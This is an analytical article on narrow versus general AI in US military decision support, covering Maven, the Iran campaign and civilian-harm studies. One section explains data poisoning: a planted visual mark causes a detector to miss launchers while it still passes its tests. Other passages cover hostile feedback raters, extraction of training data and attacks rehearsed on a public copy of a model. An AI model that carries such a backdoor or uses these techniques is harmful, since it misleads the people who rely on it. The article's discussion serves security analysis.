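# Narrow versus general AI in high-stakes military decision support

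## What military decision support is, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

Military decision support is the work of gathering and interpreting information and laying out options so that a commander can decide what to do. Staff officers do most of this work. Computers have helped since the 1970s, at first by following decision trees that specialists wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, interpret or present information, or to suggest actions, while a person decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, nominate targets, plan operations and compare courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for a commander.

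For most of that history, each system did one job. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can each do many, such as summarising an intercepted message, drafting an order and proposing a plan of attack. The US military now runs both kinds of system, often through the same interface. People who study and use them disagree about which kind should advise someone whose decisions may kill people.

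An AI-DSS leaves it to a person to act on its output, whereas an autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn against overstating this difference. A person can approve a recommendation without thinking about it, and the word "support" presumes that the software helps, which they do not take for granted.

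### What the software does

In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) concede that the literature has no single clean definition of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). They instead list six functions and say that an AI-DSS performs all of them.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
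|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a connected, current store of it | Drone images, weather reports, unit positions and social media posts go into one database |
| Generate | Draws from that store what a particular user needs | A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition first, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An officer on watch sets up a screen showing only what that watch requires |
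| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | Once a person approves a target, the software sends the fire order to an artillery unit |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | An allied headquarters receives a version without the details it may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | The software reads the status of the guns from the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype it |

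Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco used one large American system, the Maven Smart System, as their baseline, so the six functions in their definition describe a platform with many parts. A program that only finds tanks in photographs would not meet the definition, even though it helps people make decisions.

Wood and colleagues use the term more loosely. They count as an AI-DSS Clearview AI's face recognition tool, which performs a single task using what the company says are 10 billion images. They also include MetaConstellation, a product of the data company Palantir, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, runs image and text models on them, and lets users ask questions in plain English. Their looser usage suits the present dispute better, because the dispute is about what kind of AI should give the advice, and one platform may contain several kinds.

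The outputs vary as much as the software. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them into descriptions of what has happened, predictions of what will probably happen, and prescriptions for what to do about it. A map of last night's radar contacts and a ranked list of buildings to bomb both count as decision support, but errors in them have very different consequences.

### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

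Armed forces sort decisions into levels. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as which gun fires at which vehicle. Operational decisions combine many engagements into a campaign. Strategic decisions determine whether to fight a war and with what aims. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco illustrate the range with famous mistakes. Their example at the highest level is Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Their tactical examples are NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

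At the tactical level, an AI-DSS might suggest a weapon based on the target's location, the effect of each available weapon, the risk to civilians and the rules of engagement. At the operational level, uses include detecting, checking, nominating and ranking targets across a whole theatre.

Operational work can be laborious. Planning air strikes, for example, takes 72 hours under American doctrine. Planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft that can carry it through the defences, and each aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. When matches fail, they start again. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that much of the target list has recently been kept in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. They think an AI-DSS could shorten the cycle considerably, and that getting the data is the main obstacle, ahead of writing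 the software.

Strategic uses include early warning, war games and forecasts of how an adversary will respond. As of September 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues found that most reported uses were at the two lower levels, with few public details about strategic ones. They add that decisions at one level can affect another. For example, a decision about where to move ammunition, though not itself a decision to use force, affects which uses of force are possible a week later.

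### Narrow, general and adaptive

A narrow AI system is built and tested for one defined task, with a fixed kind of input and output. For example, it might take in images and draw boxes around the vehicles in them. A general system can handle many tasks without being built separately for each. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group traces the difference to training. Developers train a traditional model for a single task, such as recognising images or predicting stock prices. They train a foundation model, the group's term for the kind of model behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, on data broad enough for it to learn patterns useful for many tasks. Customers then adapt the model to their own tasks.

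General systems in this sense are already in routine office use in the American military. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, offers Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles unclassified work, and the same person can use it for both a travel form and a planning document.

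Writers often treat whether a system changes as part of the distinction between narrow and general AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that narrow systems "do one task and stay fixed" while generative models "do many tasks and change constantly." This may fairly describe most of what the Pentagon has bought, but both narrow and general systems can be either fixed or adaptive. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after fielding, whether because engineers retrain it, a supplier updates the model, or users give it new material to work from.

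| | Fixed after fielding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A rule-based aid that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed | An image detector that engineers keep retraining on better drone footage |
| General | A language model whose internal settings, instructions and reference documents all stay frozen | The language model inside the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon replaced in 2026 |

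Nadibaidze and colleagues use the range calculator as an example of older software that always returns the same output for the same input. It is barely AI by present standards. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s contained more sophisticated software called expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and people at the time called that AI.

A language model's behaviour will still change after developers freeze its weights, the numbers set by training, if someone rewrites its standing instructions or replaces the documents it consults. The model counts as fixed only if its weights, instructions and documents all stay the same. Even then, it may word its answer to the same question differently on two occasions, because such models usually select words partly at random. A test can measure this variability, which is different from adaptation, a change in the system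 being tested.

Adaptivity and generality need to be kept separate because they raise different objections. One objection to adaptive systems is that yesterday's test results are weak evidence of how the system will behave today, which applies to the retrained detector as much as to the chatbot. General systems face the objection that nobody can list everything they might do, and freezing the model does not resolve this. Wood and colleagues make the broader complaint that critics of "military AI" routinely criticize one type of system and assume that their criticism applies to the rest.

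### How Maven grew from a detector into a platform

Maven, the system at the centre of most of this debate, has occupied more than one cell of that table. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 as what *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) calls "a narrow experiment". American drones over the Middle East were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that the total had passed 4 million hours by 2019. Thousands of people labelled and sorted data, which engineers used to train convolutional neural networks. These image models learn from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which objects. The plan was to keep retraining them as better data came in. By the end of 2017 the project was supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir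 became the main contractor.

The Maven Smart System platform grew out of this project. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well". Two years later it was central to the corps' targeting.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the steps a user follows. A computer vision model finds a possible target in a satellite or drone feed and puts a yellow box around it. The user checks the label and selects the target. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March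 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

Palantir added language models to the software through a layer it calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In a 2023 demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary English and received proposed courses of action. In November 2024 the company announced a partnership with Anthropic to put Claude on classified networks, which no other leading AI company had yet reached.

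Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. The fivefold figure, which CSIS repeats from Manson's book, is based on that official's word.

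With this addition Maven became a combined system, in which a general model calls on narrow tools and databases and presents their results to the user. It also became adaptive in an unusually abrupt way when the Pentagon replaced that general model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits the company wanted on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and began removing Claude from its systems. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael also said users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, confirmed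 the switch in October.

Users' impressions provide some evidence about convenience but very little about whether the advice improved. Such changes will continue because the Pentagon's strategy calls for fielding new frontier models within 30 days of release.

Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had expanded to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The office in charge, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now the Super Intelligence Office, and in November its spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after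 Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

### The reported scale

Advocates of military AI most often cite the finding that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The finding comes from research on the XVIII Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS ties it to a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the corps' performance to 2022. Because it compares an exercise with a war, the finding is good evidence about staff labour but much weaker evidence about accuracy against an enemy who hides.

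Figures from actual combat are available from the war in Iran, where the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000 and calls it a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven.

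It is unclear how many of those targets were proposed by any AI model, or by a language model in particular. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. The Decoder, summarising the Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. The safest reading is that 1,000 is the number of targets struck, rather than the number AI proposed.

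Stanley put the campaign's total at "13,000 targets in 38 days", as reported in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That is an average of about 340 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the same total from a White House accounting, with a partial breakdown of more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Kane and Chaudhry call the 13,000 "strikes", but one target can take several strikes, so the two counts may differ. Central Command had counted 5,500 targets by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

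All of these totals come from the government that fought the campaign, and they measure volume, not how many targets were mistakes. One strike on the first day killed at least 175 people at a school, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, to about 20 billion tokens at one point. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, so the general part of Maven was used heavily, whatever the tasks were.

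Other armed forces have adopted similar tools. Ukrainian commanders use the Delta battlefield management platform, and Ukrainian gunners use the Kropyva artillery program, although Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders often cannot tell whether such tools contain AI or older automation. Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to identify targets, and people who spoke to the Post said it also uses Maven. NATO has adopted Maven too, and researchers at a Chinese university have used DeepSeek's language model to generate military simulations.

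### Four positions and the questions that divide them

Supporters of narrow systems want each piece of advice to come from a tool built for one job, because people can examine such a tool. Supporters of general, adaptive systems reply that new problems keep arising in war for which nobody has built a tool. Some writers reject the choice and hold that neither kind can replace a commander's judgement. Others would have a general model handle language and narrow tools handle detection and calculation.

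Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, each with some vocabulary of its own.

- What can people or machines learn when wars are few and feedback is poor? Feedback is information, arriving after a judgement, that shows whether it was right. Learning a success rate, or measuring one, takes repeated trials: many sufficiently similar cases with known outcomes.
- What can anyone test before use? Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real use. Both run into distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in the field. A developer may gather the results into a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
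- When should commanders trust the advice? The familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The goal is calibrated trust, reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand.
- Which kind of system makes escalation likelier? Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it.

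## The case for narrow, purpose-built systems

The best-known case for narrow military systems comes from safety engineering, in which engineers assess whether an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe to operate. Its most prominent advocate, Heidy Khlaaf, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group. She previously worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems, then helped OpenAI with its first safety frameworks. Her co-authors are Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, of the messaging service Signal.

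Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, conclude that armed forces may have to insulate their AI from commercial foundation models altogether. The reasoning is spread over several papers and interviews. Put together, it goes like this:

1. If a system has one defined task, its buyer can write a specification that says what counts as success and what counts as failure.
2. With a specification in hand, testers can measure how often the system fails.
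3. If the developers know where the training data came from, someone can check it for errors and tampering.
4. An adversary has fewer ways to corrupt or study a small private system than a large public one.
5. Commercial general models have no single task, learn from data nobody can fully trace, and are open to anyone with an account.
6. So armed forces should keep their own systems apart from them.

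### A task that someone can specify

Suppose an army wants software that marks armoured vehicles in daytime drone video. The specification can name the camera, the altitude, the region and the vehicles that count. Testers run the software on footage containing 100 such vehicles. It draws 90 boxes, 80 of them around armoured vehicles, so it has missed 20 vehicles and drawn 10 wrong boxes. A miss leaves an enemy tank alone, while a wrong box may put a farmer's tractor on a target list, so the army will probably want a separate limit for each error, and it can set both limits before it buys the software.

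Software that advises a commander is harder to test, because nobody can list the questions it will get and most of them have no known correct answer to check against. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw a comparison with aircraft approval, in which regulators certify a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and have no standard test for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and West argue that a language model's score on puzzles is equally uninformative about how well it will find targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that the safety tests AI companies run before releasing a model cover neither military decision support nor international law.

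Safety engineers also set numerical limits on failure. Khlaaf and West reproduce a scale called safety integrity levels, which grades a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level it may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and at the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. The scale does not apply directly to a target detector, which is not a protective function, but it indicates how much reliability engineers in other dangerous industries expect. Khlaaf's figures for military AI are far below that standard. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she put Maven's average accuracy as low as 50 percent.

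The coin toss is a bad comparison because a coin has only two sides, whereas a detector has to pick out a few objects from a whole landscape. A detector that found half the tanks in a desert would be doing far better than chance. The figure also combines missed objects with incorrect bounding boxes, which matters because, by Khlaaf's own argument, nobody can tell what "50 percent" measures without a specification.

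Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the standard because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to use other standards as well, but a weaker reason to drop the human comparison, since a commander choosing between the software and a room of tired analysts would want to know which makes more mistakes.

### Data that someone can check

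A model learns associations from examples, so anyone who can slip examples into its training data can choose some of those associations, which is called data poisoning. For example, an adversary could get pictures of its missile launchers into a detector's training set, with each launcher bearing a certain painted mark and labelled as a lorry. The detector would learn to associate the mark with lorries. It would still recognise unmarked launchers and so pass its tests, but in a war it would miss the launchers that carry the mark.

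The training data for a commercial language model includes much of the open web, where anyone can publish. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can guarantee their material will end up in data sets collected on that scale. Khlaaf told PBS that Russia and China already put out propaganda meant to skew language models, and that by Anthropic's own account about 250 documents are enough to change a model's behaviour. The small number is alarming, but making a model misjudge one kind of target on cue is harder than changing its behaviour in some way, and we can infer little from the 250-document figure about how hard it would be.

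Attackers can tamper with a model through human feedback as well as through web data. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers and then train it towards the answers the raters prefer, so a hostile rater could mark down good answers on selected topics. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want traceability, a documented record of every part of the development process, including the data and the labour. Military and safety-critical buyers already require this for other equipment, but suppliers of commercial models usually cannot provide it.

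A narrow system's data is not automatically easier to audit. Thousands of people labelled images for Project Maven, and each was a possible point of entry, although an army can at least vet its labellers. Clearview AI's tool does only face recognition, yet according to Wood and colleagues the company built it by scraping pictures from the internet, including 2 billion from Russian social media, and its overall reliability remains unclear. Data can be audited when someone has controlled its collection. That control is easier with a single-task system because the data set can be smaller, but the buyer still has to insist on it.

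### Keeping the system out of reach

An adversary who wants to fool a commercial model can open an account and practise. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, such a customer might use the model's answers alone to work out whether a given record was in the training data, recover parts of that data, or train a copy of the model. Inputs that fool one model also tend to fool others, so if a company has adapted its public model for the armed forces, an attack rehearsed on the public version may work on the military one.

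They also worry about leaks in the other direction. Commercial models are trained on large amounts of personal information, which a hostile intelligence service would want for choosing people to watch or kill. So besides keeping commercial models out of military systems, they want to keep personal information out of commercial training data.

The supplier can also change the model. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf gives the example of Grok, which praised Hitler after its developers rewrote its standing instructions. If a company can change a model's behavior that much by accident, it or an intruder could do so on purpose, and a military customer might not notice a subtler change.

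Khlaaf and colleagues write that a general model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe its outputs could still extract data from it. They ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible and more accurate, but don't promise that they will be. Secrecy also limits testing, because only people its owner lets in can probe a classified detector, whereas thousands of outsiders probe a commercial model and report its flaws. The security argument for separation seems sound for attacks that require practice on a public copy, and weaker for attacks by insiders.

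### One system in one use

Wood and colleagues arrive at a similar demand from a different starting point. They want people to stop arguing about "AI" at all. Following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, they treat it as an enabling technology like electricity. People can judge whether a particular electric fence is acceptable in war, but not whether electricity is. Similarly, they argue, people can only judge a discrete AI system together with its purpose.

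If they are right, "decision support for commanders" is too vague to approve or reject, and a buyer cannot assess a model offered for every purpose. This supports Khlaaf's side, but the argument calls for a discrete use, and a general model can have one. An army could freeze a language model, use it only to translate intercepted messages from Arabic, and measure how often it gets them wrong. Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that Israel has used language models for this job. In one instance, a model took a word like "payment" to mean "payload" and people ended up on a target list, although someone caught the error. Having translators check the model's work on a few thousand real messages would have given some idea of how common such mistakes were.

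Wood and colleagues give a reason to restrict what each system does. Anyone who wants to exclude general models even from restricted jobs must rely on the arguments about data and security, or show that narrow models are more accurate.

Khlaaf told PBS that a lot of research has found commercial general models to be much less accurate than purpose-built military ones, but she gave no figures comparing the two on the same task. The companies that sell purpose-built models agree with her, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. Markoff, a representative of one of these companies, said in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) that models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time, space and physics needed to decide which munitions must be where and when. That may be true of a language model working alone, but it doesn't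 show how well the same model would perform if it could use other software for the calculations.

### When the enemy changes

A detector learns whichever visual features separated tanks from everything else in its training pictures, and those features may not do so elsewhere. A dark rectangle with a shadow may be enough to identify a tank against desert sand, but in a snowy village the same rule picks out sheds and misses tanks under snow. This problem, called distribution shift, affected Maven early on. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Katrina Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first Maven models below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Khlaaf cites an Air Force targeting model whose owners believed it was 90 percent accurate, when its accuracy in practice was 25 percent.

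Khlaaf and West argue against general models on the grounds that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from, while war keeps producing situations that nobody has seen before. The claim about neural networks no longer holds in its absolute form, because general models now solve problems that appear nowhere in their training data. But a model may still fail in an unfamiliar situation without giving any sign of it, and past successes elsewhere do not rule that out.

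The bigger problem is that modern narrow detectors are also deep neural networks, trained on a much narrower range of data. The Air Force model was built for targeting. Khlaaf's figures for Maven date from about two years before her March 2026 interview. At that earlier point, Maven still relied on image models and did not yet include Claude. Her most striking evidence of unreliability therefore comes from narrow systems, the kind she prefers.

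An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose. Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and sheet-metal sheds onto tanks to protect them against drones, so a detector trained on bare tanks has to identify a shape that was not in its training data. Decoys create the opposite problem by presenting the expected shape without a real target. A change of tactics is even harder to handle, because software that flags columns of lorries as supply convoys will miss ammunition once the enemy moves it in family cars, however well it recognises lorries.

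Retraining the detector makes the old error rates obsolete, so the owner of a narrow system must either let it become outdated or pay for new tests after each update. Khlaaf replies, in effect, that this is still better than the alternative. She grants that task-specific models had accuracy problems, but wants the military to work on those instead of moving to less predictable models. A clear specification also helps the user recognize when to stop relying on the tool. If it shows that the tests covered only bare tanks in summer, an officer looking at caged tanks in January has reason to doubt the detector's results.

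### Early Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, worked with The Intercept to publish *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of a narrow system used in war. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, by Manson's account, Maven's image models reached the Baledogle air base in Somalia. Bot Mutiny gives the counts. The last row shows the number of civilians killed per 100 strikes.

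| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the counts are small (roughly nine strikes in the earlier period and a little over thirty in the later one), so the difference could easily be chance.

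The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now! that this replaced a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed with one of reasonable certainty. Permission to strike also moved down the chain of command, and the military made more use of private contractors. The timing points to these changes as a cause, since an earlier Airwars analysis found that strikes surged from July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The "before" period in the Airwars study therefore covers two sets of rules.

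No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, so the study can only compare strikes before and after the software reached the country, and some of the later ones may not have involved it. The military may not know either. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether particular air strikes had relied on AI. The number of deaths is also disputed, and US Africa Command's figures would leave the study with nothing to compare. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, the command had admitted to two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

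The study does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths, and the Intercept version acknowledges that other factors contributed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but it leaves open whether Maven prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more.

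A narrow task makes it possible to measure a system carefully, but whether anyone insists on doing so depends on how much they mind its mistakes. On paper, Maven in 2017 was close to what Khlaaf asks for. It had one task, and its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. But Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

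### A correct detection and a wrong target

One incident in the same investigation shows a different problem. In October 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The surviving passenger, Barakat, told NPR that he and his friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

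If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. The mistake was treating that vehicle as an enemy, a step that no test of vehicle detection would have covered. Khlaaf and West describe a similar gap in an Israeli program that used mobile phone tower data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Even if an audit confirmed that such a program counted phones correctly, a strike that relied on its estimate could still kill a family it had missed.

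The critics' best-known examples of harmful military AI are also narrow systems. Khlaaf and colleagues say that Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli targeting systems, are not foundation models. They still attribute much of their concern about civilian deaths in Gaza to these two systems, because they relied on faulty personal data and inexact approximations. Lawfare argues more broadly that the problem behind the American strike on the Iranian school in February 2026 is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

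Khlaaf and West answer that proper safety engineering has always validated the whole system in its actual use, not just each component, so an engineer who did this work for the phone-counting program would have asked about children. They also point out that errors build up when one algorithm feeds another. Suppose three programs find a vehicle, identify its owner and judge whether the owner is a fighter, and that each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three will be right only 73 percent of the time. In their view, putting a language model into such a chain adds another source of error that is harder to inspect than the rest.

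Assessing the whole chain from camera to strike is a good approach, but it gives up some of what made narrow systems attractive. A test on labelled pictures can establish whether a system has drawn a box around a lorry. A specification for the whole chain must also define who counts as a fighter and how sure a commander must be, and labelled pictures cannot settle those questions.

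## The case for general, adaptive systems

No one can build a narrow tool until someone defines its task, and in war the need for a tool often arises before then. When the war with Iran began, the political adviser at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, faced hundreds of pages of State Department cables. Some concerned access to bases and permission to fly over other countries, so one paragraph could force planners to reroute a whole day's aircraft. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technicians working beside the staff quickly built a tool that summarised the relevant cables and answered questions about them. The technicians built about 33 applications in the first two weeks.

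Supporters of general systems think that much of a headquarters' work is like this, and that a model that can take on any of it is more useful than a collection of single-purpose tools.

### Problems that nobody listed

Designers can list many of the problems a headquarters will face, but the enemy is looking for others. A staff may have one program that ranks targets and another that schedules refuelling tankers, but none that helps when a neighbouring state stops them using an air base. The staff then have to work out which missions depended on that base, which aircraft can go elsewhere and what to tell the allies who were expecting them. A general model can at least start on all three tasks.

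Commanders' questions also require combining kinds of data that narrow tools process separately. Whether a brigade can still cross a river on Thursday may depend on a weather forecast, the weight limit of a bridge, the brigade's fuel, last night's drone pictures and an intercepted phone call. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A narrow tool can process any one source, but staff have had to combine the results. Much of the material is prose, such as orders and interrogation reports, which an image detector cannot use.

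A language model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples, where an image detector may need thousands of labelled pictures. For example, given two old supply reports with an officer's one-line summary of each, a model will usually summarise a third report in the same way. Engineers call this in-context learning because the examples are in the text the model is working from, and its weights do not change. This matters in war because, when an enemy starts doing something new, the first three cases may be the only ones available. However, three cases are too few to show how often the model gets the new task right.

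Transportation Command's experience supports this argument less clearly than it first appears to. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, asked for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. If technicians can build a tool in a day, a headquarters can meet new problems with new narrow tools. But the technicians almost certainly built the cable reader by adding data and instructions to a general language model, because training software to read diplomatic prose takes longer than a day.

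Park, of South Korea's defence ministry, and co-authors Shim and Kim (2026) argue in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that military planning is becoming too much for human planners. They point out that units now move faster and that sensors and weapons have longer ranges, so each headquarters has a larger area to plan for, often with fewer soldiers. They propose combining learned models with written rules because officers must be able to justify a plan. They concede that there are few public evaluations of systems that automate planning from start to finish.

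A Belfer Center essay on war planning makes a more ambitious claim for AI agents, models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Such agents could survey the limits on a force in every domain at once and find options the staff had missed. They could also reduce groupthink and favour-chasing, because software has no career to protect. However, language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, and if every headquarters consults the same model, they will all share its blind spots.

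Cost is another attraction. The Harvard study group at the Belfer Center notes that smaller states that can't afford to train their own model can license and adapt a commercial one.

### Two kinds of speed

The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out the official case in an AI strategy dated January 9, under the slogan "speed wins". The department wants feedback from users within days and intends to keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

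Fast updates could keep an army's software current for more of the time. If an enemy changes its decoys every 30 days, an army that needs three days to update its software has the right software for 27 of those days. If the update takes 25 days, the army has the right software for only five, and if it takes longer than 30, the software is always out of date.

Enemy adaptation is mainly a reason to get new information into the system quickly. The department's rule of fielding new commercial models within 30 days does not follow from it, because the rule ties updates to AI companies' schedules, which are unrelated to the enemy's decoys. A model released in October has no information about a decoy that first appeared in November. Somebody has to give it a description of the decoy, and an older model can use the same description. A newer model may reason better about the description, which is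 a good reason to want one.

Speed can also mean how fast the software produces an answer. West Point's Modern War Institute calls time the most compelling measure of AI's effectiveness in targeting. Time is the easiest measure to take, but its value depends on how many of the fast answers would work. Researchers have tested that mostly on courses of action.

### How a language model drafts a plan

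The best-documented early system is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded. They used it to plan an attack across a river.

1. The developers write standing instructions. These tell the model that it assists a commander, summarise the forms of attack and defence in Army doctrine, and list the two commands it may give: move a unit somewhere and fight whatever it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit.
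2. The staff add the mission in plain text (cross the river, destroy the enemy, seize an objective in the far corner of the map), the position of each bridge, and a list of every known unit on both sides.
3. The model returns one or more courses of action. Each has a name, a short account of the strategy and a command for every friendly unit, which the software draws on a map as arrows.
4. An officer comments in ordinary English, and the model redraws the plan.
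5. Once the officer approves it, a simulator plays the plan out several times and reports the losses on each side.

In the experiment, the officer's comments were the same each time. The first was to attack the enemy's aircraft with both aviation units. The second was to hold one bridge with the scouts and split the other ground forces into two groups, each heading for the enemy's artillery. Because these instructions are detailed, part of any improvement is due to the person who wrote them.

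The simulator was a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. A side earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge or died. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Without human comments, the text-only version outscored every earlier AI method on average. The best version with comments came within 3.4 percent of a human expert, who had the advantage of steering the units by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle.

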